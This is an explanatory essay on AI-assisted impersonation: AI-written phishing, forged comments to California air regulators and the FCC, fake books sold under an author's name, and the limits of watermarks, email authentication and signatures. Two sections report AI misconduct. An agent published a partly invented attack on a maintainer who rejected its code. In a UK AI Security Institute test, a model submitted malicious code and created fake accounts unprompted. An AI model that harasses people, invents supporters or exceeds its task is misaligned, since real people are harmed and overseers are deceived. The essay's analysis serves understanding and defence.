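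These slips are stronger evidence of AI use than comments in an email's code, especially the second, which left the chatbot's notes visible. They also suggest that a person was still copying text between the chatbot and the mailbox, so the model had reduced the labour but not eliminated it. Only careless scammers reveal this much, so these cases can't show how many others use the same method or whether they have automated more of the work.

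Strauss reports that within several months, the editor scam more than doubled the number of names on her list of impersonated people and companies. This growth is evidence that the scam spread quickly, but the list doesn't measure how many authors paid.

The long correspondence is unusual compared with ordinary phishing. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that phishing senders rarely put any effort into answering when researchers posed as cautious recipients and asked for more information. Pursuing authors for weeks makes more sense for a scammer if a model writes the replies, as Herley's economics of targeting would suggest.

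### Cheaper frauds or new ones

False invoices and flattering letters from bogus publishers are much older than chatbots. In the Barracuda study, AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than human ones, but their demands were no more urgent. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* reports that Hoxhunt's researchers also say AI amplifies existing techniques instead of replacing them. Companies that sell protection have a commercial reason to call the threat new, which makes them somewhat more credible when they say it isn't.

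Fraud also changes for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 with a historical collection. In fake-invoice emails, the share of requests that asked the victim to continue offline, for instance by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Criminals varied their stories a great deal, but 73% of all the recent emails still asked the reader to follow a link.

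The argument that AI brings something new to fraud rests on lower costs. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), attackers used to choose between cheap but ineffective generic messages and effective but expensive individual ones. If a model can write individual messages for a few cents, attackers no longer have to choose. The campaigns against authors look like an early result. Few novelists have enough money to justify weeks of skilled correspondence by a person, but many could be worth pursuing if a chatbot drafts every reply.

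The evidence so far better supports the view that AI makes old frauds cheaper. Fraud that depends on convincingly imitating how one particular person writes would be more clearly new, but none of these sources documents a payment obtained that way. The false executives wrote too little to have a recognisable voice, and the false Epstein didn't sound like anyone in particular. Such a payment could easily have gone unnoticed, though, because the FBI has no category for this kind of fraud and email filters don't check for it.

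Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the Barracuda study, expects impersonation to become more effective as voice cloning spreads, but says nobody needs to worry about AI-generated spam as long as it remains text, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. That may be fair for junk advertising, which most people delete, but it seems too relaxed for business email compromise, where a few plausible lines to the right clerk can obtain a large payment.

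## Cases of forged public comments and damaged reputations

The air regulator for Los Angeles checked a suspicious batch of more than 20,000 public comments but could not establish how many were genuine. Forgery should be easier to prove in public comments than in emails, which usually stay in private mailboxes, because comments to a public agency go on file under names that anyone can try to contact.

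### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California. In 2025 its board considered two rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have faced rising sales targets for heat pumps and a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

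More than 20,000 emails arrived opposing the rules. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells advocacy campaign software advertised as AI-powered. The investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had run the campaign. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

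Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had already described their work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters" quickly. Clevinger said the company had approached more than half a million people in its database to produce the 20,000 messages, a return of about 4%. The district amended the rules partway through, so the campaign started again, and Klink said the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. Anyone who wrote in both rounds would count twice, so the 20,000 emails may have come from fewer than 20,000 people.

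### What five replies can establish

The district's cybersecurity staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three knew nothing about the one in their name.

Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to show what share of the comments were false. Even if the five people were a random sample of everyone named, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because they chose to reply. People whose names were used by a stranger may have been more likely to answer than people who wrote their own comments, which would make the share of denials too high. It could also be too low if the sender attached made-up email addresses to real names, because the district's question would then never have reached those people.

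The result depends almost entirely on the 167 who didn't answer.

| Assumption about the 167 | False comments among the 172 | Same share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them approved their comments | 3 (1.7%) | about 350 |
| They would deny at the same rate as the five | 103 (60%) | about 12,000 |
| None of them approved their comments | 170 (98.8%) | about 19,800 |

The last column also assumes that the district picked the 172 at random. So the check is fairly good evidence that some comments were false, but it can't show whether a few hundred were false or nearly all of them. Even the three denials could be mistaken, since a person who filled in a web form months earlier might have forgotten it.

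A low response rate isn't evidence of forgery either. Only 3% of people answered the district, but by Clevinger's figures only about 4% responded to CiviClick, and most people ignore unexpected emails from organisations. A better check would follow up by phone or post until most of a random sample had answered. If 60 of 100 such people denied writing the comments, the district could conclude that the true share was probably between 50% and 70%.

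A Sierra Club campaigner also tried to contact people on the list, and all four he reached denied sending anything, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. That brings the denials to seven out of nine. But the Sierra Club supported the rules, and it isn't clear how many people he tried to contact or how he chose them.

The emails contained other clues. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted, which suggests that nobody read the message carefully before it went out. Several messages in different people's names came from a single CiviClick address. This is weaker evidence, because a platform that sends emails on its users' behalf might well use one address for all of them.

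### Whether AI wrote them

CiviClick denies sending any email without the person's consent. It also denies using AI to write the messages in this campaign, although Clevinger confirmed to Takemura that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The company says the software asks a supporter a few questions, such as how higher costs would affect the family budget, and drafts an email from the answers. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

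The denial about consent matters more here, because an email that a supporter read and approved isn't impersonation, even if AI drafted it. The case is harder when a supporter clicks a button to oppose a new fee and never sees the resulting letter. She agreed with the cause, but it is hard to say she approved the words.

According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district's staff examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but reached no definite conclusion about whether AI was involved. Even a definite conclusion would not have shown whether the people named had agreed to the messages.

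Later accounts often overstated the evidence. The reprinted headline called the comments AI-generated, although the article acknowledged that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. A coalition of Californian local governments wrote that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of the messages, but the district had heard from only three. The coalition's remark appears in *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation.

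### Whether the comments changed the vote

Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and insiders at the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. This is plausible, since the vote would have tied if one member had switched sides. But Klink was speaking in an advertisement for the company he had hired, and as a consultant he benefits from taking credit for a win.

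The board was under other pressure too. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many objectors worried about costs. A few weeks earlier, the US Attorney in Los Angeles had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. No member appears to have said publicly that the emails decided their vote, and it is unclear from this record what the board would have done without them.

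In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun, and none seems to have been announced since. The district was considering checking names more aggressively, using a secure website for comments, and requiring commenters to prove they are human. The last measure would stop bots but not people who comment under someone else's name.

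### Eighty-five emails in the Bay Area

There is stronger evidence of impersonation in a much smaller campaign near San Francisco. Bay Area Air District board members received emails asking for more study of the economic effects of pollution rules. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. San Francisco Chronicle reporters then contacted people whose names were on them, and at least ten said they had neither written nor agreed to the message. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* quotes one of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo: "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

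At least 10 of the 85 emails, or about 12%, were false. Any comparable minimum for the South Coast emails is far lower. The Bay Area emails also went straight to board members instead of into the public record, so without the records request the people named might never have learned of them.

The Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business association called the Bay Area Council, sent the emails through a platform called Speak4. Speak4 advertises AI features, as CiviClick does, but it's possible that neither campaign used them. The coalition says it didn't. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's state air regulator, had written in a newspaper column that it did, and the column's distributor had to issue a correction. The corrected column, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, still argues that the most troubling part is the use of residents'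 names without consent, an objection that applies whether or not the campaign used AI.

It remains unclear who paid for the emails. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron is a member of the Council and owns a refinery in the district. But the Chronicle had exposed the emails in March, before that quarter began, so the donation can't have paid for them in advance. It could have reimbursed the Council or supported other parts of the campaign. The Council did not answer questions about the donation's purpose.

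That spring, the air district's staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. According to Green, the recommendation followed local pushback that included the emails. As in Los Angeles, the timing is consistent with the emails having had an effect but doesn't show how much they mattered.

Officials elsewhere have uncovered similar messages by replying to them. In North Carolina, Takemura reports, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several communities received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Replying is a sensible test for a commissioner with a dozen emails, but an agency with 20,000 would need staff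 to do it.

### Eighteen million comments without a chatbot

The largest known case is older than ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC received 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake.

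A college student submitted millions of the fake comments in support of the rules, using software that made up names and addresses. Millions of others opposed the rules and used the names of real people without their consent. HeraldNet's *How do we keep AI from speaking for us in government?* notes that the broadband industry was behind a large share of the comments. According to the attorney general's 2021 report, the industry's campaign hired marketing companies to recruit supporters online, but nearly all of these companies fabricated the responses instead. Several of them paid penalties, but investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication.

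A client can therefore pay for a certain number of comments without learning where they came from. Klink recalled that CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance. Such a guarantee leaves the client with little reason to ask about the source, but it isn't evidence of forgery, since an advertiser with a large enough mailing list can predict roughly how many people will respond.

The 2017 forgers needed names and simple software but not fluent prose. They left traces that a language model could have avoided. The data scientist Jeff Kao found more than a million comments built from one template, in which software had swapped in different synonyms for each phrase. The pattern was obvious once he lined up the sentences. A model could have written each comment from scratch, with its own argument and its own anecdote about a family budget. In the experiment with letters to state legislators,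 offices answered GPT-3's letters almost as often as students' letters.

So language models probably do more to make forged comments harder to spot in bulk than to make them possible. Asking the people named whether the comments were theirs was the check that worked best in these cases, and language models don't affect it.

AI writing tools also let honest citizens send far more comments. Two residents of Kent, in England, built a service called Objector, which scans planning applications and drafts letters for people who want to object. Each letter reflects a real person's view, so no one is impersonated, but a planning office could still receive more letters than it can read. Christopher Cabaldon, the Californian senator who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that public comment relied on taking some effort, and asked how a mayor can know what matters to people if AI removes that effort.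 His bill became law in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

### Books Jane Friedman didn't write

Impersonation does more harm to a person who earns a living from her name than to one whose name appears on a single forged comment among thousands. Jane Friedman, an American who writes about the publishing business, learned from a reader in August 2023 that Amazon was selling about half a dozen books under her name that she had not written. Most were guides to writing and making money from ebooks, close to her own subject. The books had also appeared on her profile at Goodreads, a book review site that Amazon owns.

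Friedman described the episode in a blog post, *I Would Rather See My Books Get Pirated Than This* (2023). She believed that a chatbot had written the books because they read like the answers ChatGPT gave her on the same subjects. This was an informed guess, as nobody identified the seller or tested the text. When she complained, Amazon asked whether she had trademarked her name, which she hadn't, and closed the case. It removed the books after her post attracted wide attention, and an author with fewer readers might have waited much longer.

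The seller did not need to imitate Friedman's voice, because someone searching for her name might buy a book with a plausible title before reading a page. A buyer who knew her work could recognise the fake. Buyers who didn't know it might conclude that she gives bad advice, and they do the lasting damage because they have no reason to tell her.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps decide which changes go into Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a change submitted by an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions such as editing code or publishing web pages. The project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution, and it had set aside this task for newcomers. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then searched for information about Shambaugh and published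 an article on its own blog that accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his position out of insecurity.

Shambaugh responded in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's article mixed real details of his work with invented ones and guesses about his motives. He worried less about his own reputation than about what would happen to someone with secrets to hide, or to a job applicant whose prospective employer used an AI system to search for her name.

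An unnamed person later contacted Shambaugh and admitted to running the agent. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the article attacking him or reading it before publication. The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down when challenged. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely written the article on its own initiative, but he had only the operator's word for what instructions it received, and an operator who had ordered the article would have had good reason to deny it.

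If the operator's account is true, no person decided to attack Shambaugh, though someone had given the agent a combative personality, a blog and almost no supervision. The agent published an apology soon after the article, but the operator left it running for several more days before shutting it down. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had read its article but not his reply.

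The dispute then led to an actual case of false attribution when the technology news site Ars Technica, in covering the story, quoted several sentences that Shambaugh had never written or spoken. A reporter had used an AI tool to extract quotations from his blog, and the tool had made them up. The site retracted the article and apologised. The agent had published its attack under its own name, so readers knew that the opinions weren't Shambaugh's. The invented quotations were harder for anyone but him to notice, because they appeared in a trusted publication and were mild enough to sound like him.

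### Fake accounts that nobody asked for

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates AI models, gives better evidence of what a model may do without instructions to deceive. The Institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In July 2026, its staff were testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute reported that no harm resulted.

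People have invented supporters before. In 2022 several accounts, probably controlled by one group, complained to the maintainer of the compression tool XZ Utils that he was working too slowly. He eventually gave more control to a helpful newcomer, who added a hidden way to break into other people's computers. The deception lasted about two years. Mythos 5 also invented supporters during a test, though nobody had asked it to.

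The Institute replayed the scenario to find out why. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

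What the operator told the agent in Shambaugh's case is unknown. The Institute knew the instructions in its test, and they contained no request for fake accounts. But the test removed protections that ordinary users would face, so it can't show how often a model would create fake accounts in normal use.

### Who can deny it

These cases involve three different wrongs, and each calls for a different kind of proof.

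The Bay Area emails, the fake Friedman books and the Ars Technica quotations all falsely attributed words to real people. Those people can deny the words, and their denials carry weight because they know what they wrote. Authorship verification could support Friedman, because there is plenty of her own published writing to compare with a whole book, but it probably couldn't support someone named on a three-sentence comment.

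When a comment is attributed to an invented person, no real person can come forward to deny writing it. The college student's millions of commenters and Mythos 5's fake accounts could be exposed only by showing that the people didn't exist, for example by checking addresses or noticing that the accounts all appeared at once. Comparing writing styles might show that one author was behind several accounts. This kind of fraud damages no real person's reputation, but it gives the official or maintainer a false idea of how many people care.

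The agent's article made claims about Shambaugh but did not impersonate him. The agent had signed it, so proving who wrote it would not have helped him. He needed to show that the claims were wrong, and a detector that flagged the article as machine-written could not have shown whether they were.

A single campaign can combine all three. Someone could write a false accusation, publish it in the name of a real colleague and invent a dozen readers who agree with it. The colleague's denial would expose the forged signature, but it would not show that the accusation was false or that the readers were invented.

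### The liar's dividend

Once people know that such forgeries exist, a guilty person can claim to be the victim of one. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. A politician who sent an embarrassing email could say a chatbot wrote it.

*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments that measured the effect in more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, followed by responses that the researchers had written. The politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation in some responses, and apologised or said nothing in others.

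The researchers expected a false denial to work in one of two ways. It could create uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more, or rally supporters by blaming the story on opponents who want to bring the politician down. Both versions raised support for the politician, among the politician's own party and among other voters, and both worked better than apologising or staying silent. Neither lowered people's trust in the media generally.

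False denials helped the politician when participants had read a written report of the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen video of it. Readers of a report have to trust the journalist, and a denial gives them someone else to trust instead. People who watched the video can believe the denial only if they doubt what they saw and heard the politician say.

Video may have lost some of this protection since then, because generated video has improved greatly and people who have seen convincing fakes may find a false denial easier to accept. The experiments measured people's reactions to a single denial, but a real scandal usually brings further reporting that can strengthen or discredit the politician's story.

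The finding about text matters more for written impersonation. Readers already accept denials of written reports, and someone denying a message can now plausibly say that a model imitated their style. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested reports about politicians, not leaked messages in the politicians' own words, so the effect on a leaked email could be larger or smaller. If a politician used a chatbot to draft an email he really sent, a detector could correctly flag the text as AI-generated, and he could cite that result as evidence that he never sent it.

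Officials can benefit in the same way from doubts about public comments. Dylan Plummer, the Sierra Club adviser who campaigned for an investigation in California, warned in Planning Magazine that every batch of AI comments makes all comments less credible. An agency that receives genuine objections to an unpopular rule could then dismiss them as another bot campaign. This may already have happened to genuine opponents of the South Coast rules. Nichols writes of a "flood of fake comments", but two of the five people who answered the district had sent the comments submitted in their names.

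## Ways to prove who sent a message

A citizen whose genuine comment looks suspicious needs a way to show that she sent it, and Ruth, the bookkeeper, needs a way to check that an email came from Martin. The marking systems that AI companies introduced in 2026 provide evidence of which software produced the words, but not of who sent them.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider builds into generated text so that a detector can recognise it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model chooses each token, a random number generator selects a favoured set from the vocabulary. The previous token determines the selection, so the favoured set changes at every step. The software then slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens. This makes almost no difference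 after "Barack", where "Obama" is nearly certain. When several words would fit equally well, the model picks a favoured one more often than chance would predict.

Someone who knows the secret rule can recreate the sets and count how many words in a text come from them. The test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words tested (real systems count tokens instead), g is the number from the favoured set, and γ is the share expected by chance. The result is how many standard deviations g is above the count expected by chance.

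Suppose γ is 0.5 and the model picks favoured words 65% of the time. A 200-word text then contains 130 favoured words instead of the 100 expected by chance, which gives a z of 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which human writing would exceed only about three times in 100,000. A 40-word watermarked message contains 26 favoured words instead of the 20 expected by chance, so z is only 1.9. About 4% of human messages of that length would contain at least as many by luck. For the 22-word email to Ruth, z would average 1.4, so a watermark of this strength would be useless for a message that short.

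A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, a small open model produced 200-token passages in which about 80% of the tokens were favoured, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were predictable, such as text the model had memorised. But even with 80% favoured tokens, a 22-word email would average a detection score of only 2.8. Office email also uses many stock phrases, which leave a model few choices of wording.

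### The watermarks now in use

Google's SynthID-Text watermarks text by choosing words through a tournament. As Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the model draws several candidate tokens according to their usual probabilities, and secret functions give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The system compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and repeats this until one is left, which goes into the text. The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a passage, and watermarked text tends to have a higher average than unwatermarked text.

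When each match has two candidates, the watermark doesn't change how often each token is chosen, on average over the random scores. The tournament therefore needn't make the prose worse. Google tested this on nearly 20 million live responses from its chatbot Gemini and found that users rated watermarked and ordinary responses about equally.

According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Developers had more trouble finding out whether Google also watermarks text they get through its programming interface (API). In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone replying on Google's behalf first said no, then corrected the answer to yes.

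Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when new EU labelling duties took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as a cross between the favoured-word approach and one that leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged.

| Company | Text it marks | Who can check text for the mark |
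|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini apps and, according to the forum reply, API text | No public tool |
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations such as regulators, media and researchers, and some business customers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text if the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Ruth's firm therefore can't check an email for any of these marks. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes public checks for images, video and audio, but not text. Anthropic promised a public detection service in August, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still describes the service as a private preview. OpenAI kept its detector off the public web because the detector might miss marks or report marks that weren't there. These precautions are reasonable, since an employer or teacher could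 easily treat a result as proof, but they leave most recipients unable to use the watermark.

Even with access, the firm would need a separate detector for each company. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, proposes a central service that would send a text to every participating provider for checking. That would require agreement among the providers.

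*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports results that OpenAI has published for its detector. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where word choice is less free. If the signal weakens in shorter texts as it does in the favoured-word test, the detector would catch a 22-word email about one time in eight. This is a rough extrapolation, and detection might be worse for a stock payment request than for psychology prose. The EU code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens anyway, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*.

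If a detector found a watermark in an email from Martin, Ruth would learn only that a particular model, such as Claude, had probably handled the text. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user and can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A criminal's forgery and Martin's own draft, polished with Claude, could give the same result.

### Rewriting, open models and forged marks

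Changing some of the words weakens a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that even someone who knew the secret rule would have to replace roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove the watermark. But they assumed a strict watermark, in which every word comes from the favoured set. When OpenAI tested its own, presumably weaker, watermark, changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

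Part of the reason may be that each word choice depends on the words before it. In the published SynthID-Text experiments, the scores for a token depend on the previous four tokens, so changing one word can spoil the evidence from that word and the next four. If a quarter of the words change at random, only about 24% of positions (0.75⁵) keep their evidence.

Full paraphrasing does more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested three watermarking methods, and paraphrasing removed the mark from every text in which the detector had found it, except for one of 59 SynthID texts. The study used a research toolkit's version of SynthID, which detected the mark in only 20% of texts before paraphrasing and wrongly flagged 5.4% of human-written ones, so Google's own system may do better. But *VOW* (2026), a paper on a different watermark, also found that none of the schemes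 it tested could be reliably detected after a model paraphrased the text.

Watermarking is harder with open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a watermark whenever the model chooses a word, but someone who downloads the model controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Christ, Gunn and colleagues developed a watermark that is built into the model's parameters instead, and proved that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove it. Even if those assumptions hold in practice, only models whose makers adopt such a scheme would carry the watermark.

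A mark can also mislead if somebody changes the text and the mark survives. Suppose Martin asks a chatbot to write a polite letter to a supplier, and an enemy inserts an insulting sentence. The letter would still carry the mark, so it could look as though the chatbot wrote the insult. According to Puccetti, a mark that survives editing leaves room for this kind of forgery, while one that nobody can forge is usually easy to remove.

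Watermarks are probably most useful for studying large amounts of unedited text, such as many long comments from one provider's model. They are poorly suited to catching a short forged email, and a criminal who expects a check can use a model that doesn't add watermarks.

### What email authentication proves

Email originally had no check on the sender's address, so anyone could put any address in the From line. Three systems now make this harder. They rely on records published online by the owner of the domain, which is the part of the address after the @ sign.

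- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. But it looks up the domain of a technical return address that readers seldom see, which may differ from the one in the From line.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature that the sending server adds. The receiving server checks it with a key that the domain owner has published. A valid signature shows that the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts.
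- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the From line. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the visible one. The owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

If Martin's firm asks receivers to reject emails that fail authentication, an outsider will struggle to send Ruth an email from Martin's exact address. A forged email may still reach her if the firm's policy only collects reports.

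These checks establish which domain sent a message, but many impersonators don't need to forge a domain. A criminal can register a lookalike address with one letter changed, then publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it. His emails will pass because they come from a domain he owns. The sender of the million fake invoices registered a lookalike ServiceNow address a few days before the campaign.

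Messages from free accounts also pass authentication. The impostor posing as David Epstein wrote from Gmail, and authentication could confirm only that Gmail had sent the message. Anyone can open an account under a famous name, and many email programs show the name more prominently than the address.

A hijacked account is the most dangerous case. If a thief has Martin's password and sends the request from his real mailbox, the firm's server will sign it. The forged email would then pass authentication, which would give Ruth a reason to trust it. The firm can reduce this risk by protecting the mailbox with a second proof of identity at login, such as a hardware key.

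### Digital signatures

Martin could also sign his emails himself, instead of leaving it to the firm's server. His software would hold a private key, which he keeps secret, and a matching public key, which Ruth has. To sign an email, the software reduces it to a number h, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. In RSA, a long-established system, the signature is

s = hᵈ mod n

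where d is the private key and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Ruth's software knows only n and the public key e. It calculates sᵉ mod n and accepts the signature if the answer is h.

In a small example, n = 33, d = 7, e = 3 and the fingerprint is 4. Martin's software calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. Ruth's calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the same as the fingerprint, so the signature is valid. If an impostor had changed the account number, the fingerprint would almost certainly be different and the check would fail. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone who can split n into its prime factors (here 3 and 11) can work out d.

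A digital signature doesn't depend on how an email sounds. If the sender has a chatbot rewrite a draft and then signs the result, the signature is still valid. The signature is therefore better evidence of whether the sender approved the words than an AI-text detector or a comparison of styles. However, a thief who takes over the sender's laptop may be able to use the signing key too.

Email programs have supported personal signatures since the 1990s, through the S/MIME and OpenPGP standards, but few people use them. Each user has to obtain a key, install it on every device and replace it if it is lost or stolen. Ruth must also know that the public key is really Martin's, because an impostor can easily make a key and label it "Martin". She has to get the key from Martin directly or rely on a company that has checked his identity.

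The greater obstacle is that a signature helps only if its absence looks suspicious. As long as most genuine emails are unsigned, a forger can leave the signature out without alarming the recipient. A small firm could solve this internally by requiring signatures on all payment instructions, but it would have much more trouble getting every supplier to sign too. Individuals have little reason to start signing their emails.

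AI companies widely use digital signatures to record how a file was made or edited, rather than to prove who sent it. These signed notes, called Content Credentials, are stored in the file's metadata. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that they can disappear when people upload, convert or screenshot a file. A signed note that Claude made an invoice wouldn't show who sent the invoice or whether anyone owed the money.

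### Asking the supposed sender

Ruth can avoid most of these difficulties by phoning Martin. She must use a number she already had, because the impostor may answer any number given in the email. The impostor then has to control two separate channels to succeed, and imitating Martin's prose perfectly doesn't help with the phone call.

If the firm requires the call for certain payments, it also works when Ruth suspects nothing. Experiments found that readers rarely wonder about AI unless somebody mentions it, so a rule that depends on suspicion would often fail. The forged email discouraged a call by saying Martin was in meetings until four. With a fixed rule, Ruth would wait until four, and Martin couldn't reasonably blame her for the delay.

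A call is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the request is forged, L is the loss that the call would prevent, and c is its cost. If Ruth and Martin each spend five minutes at $30 an hour, the call costs $5. For a $50,000 invoice, it is worthwhile if more than one such request in 10,000 is forged. For a $50 purchase, the figure is one in ten, so a firm would sensibly skip the call. These sums leave out the cost of late payments and the annoyance of repeated checks, which may be why people stop making them.

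Firms can make fewer calls by checking only new payees, changed bank details and unusually large sums. This would catch the request to Ruth, which included new bank details.

The call has to reach the person who can confirm the detail in question. If a thief has hijacked a supplier's mailbox and sent new bank details, Martin may honestly confirm that the firm owes the money without knowing whether the account is right. Ruth needs to ask the supplier about the account. Cloned voices are a danger mainly when the impostor makes the call. Calling back on a known number removes most of that risk, unless the impostor has also taken over the phone line.

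For public comments, confirmation is slower and less reliable. When the South Coast air district contacted 172 people named on comments, only five answered. An agency could instead email a confirmation link as soon as a comment arrives, but a click would show only that someone controls the email address, and a forger can create an address in another person's name. Letters to registered home addresses would provide better evidence but would cost much more.

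### Proving that a commenter is a person

An official who receives 20,000 comments may care less about each commenter's name than about whether 20,000 different people wrote them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential for this purpose. A government or another trusted institution would check that each applicant is a real person and issue each only one credential. Holders could then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their names.

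The design requires issuers to limit how many credentials each person can get, or one applicant could collect thousands. It also requires that websites and issuers be unable to connect a person's activity on different sites, even if they compare records. Cryptography can meet this second requirement by letting the holder prove that she has a valid credential without showing which one. A site can still recognise a repeat visitor by a code that differs from site to site.

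Such a system would have seriously hindered the student who sent the FCC millions of comments under made-up names. It would do much less against someone who puts a neighbour's name on a single comment, because the credential shows that the sender is a person but not which person. It wouldn't help Ruth, since the fraudster who writes to her is a person too. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and a well-funded campaign could pay thousands of them to approve comments they never read.

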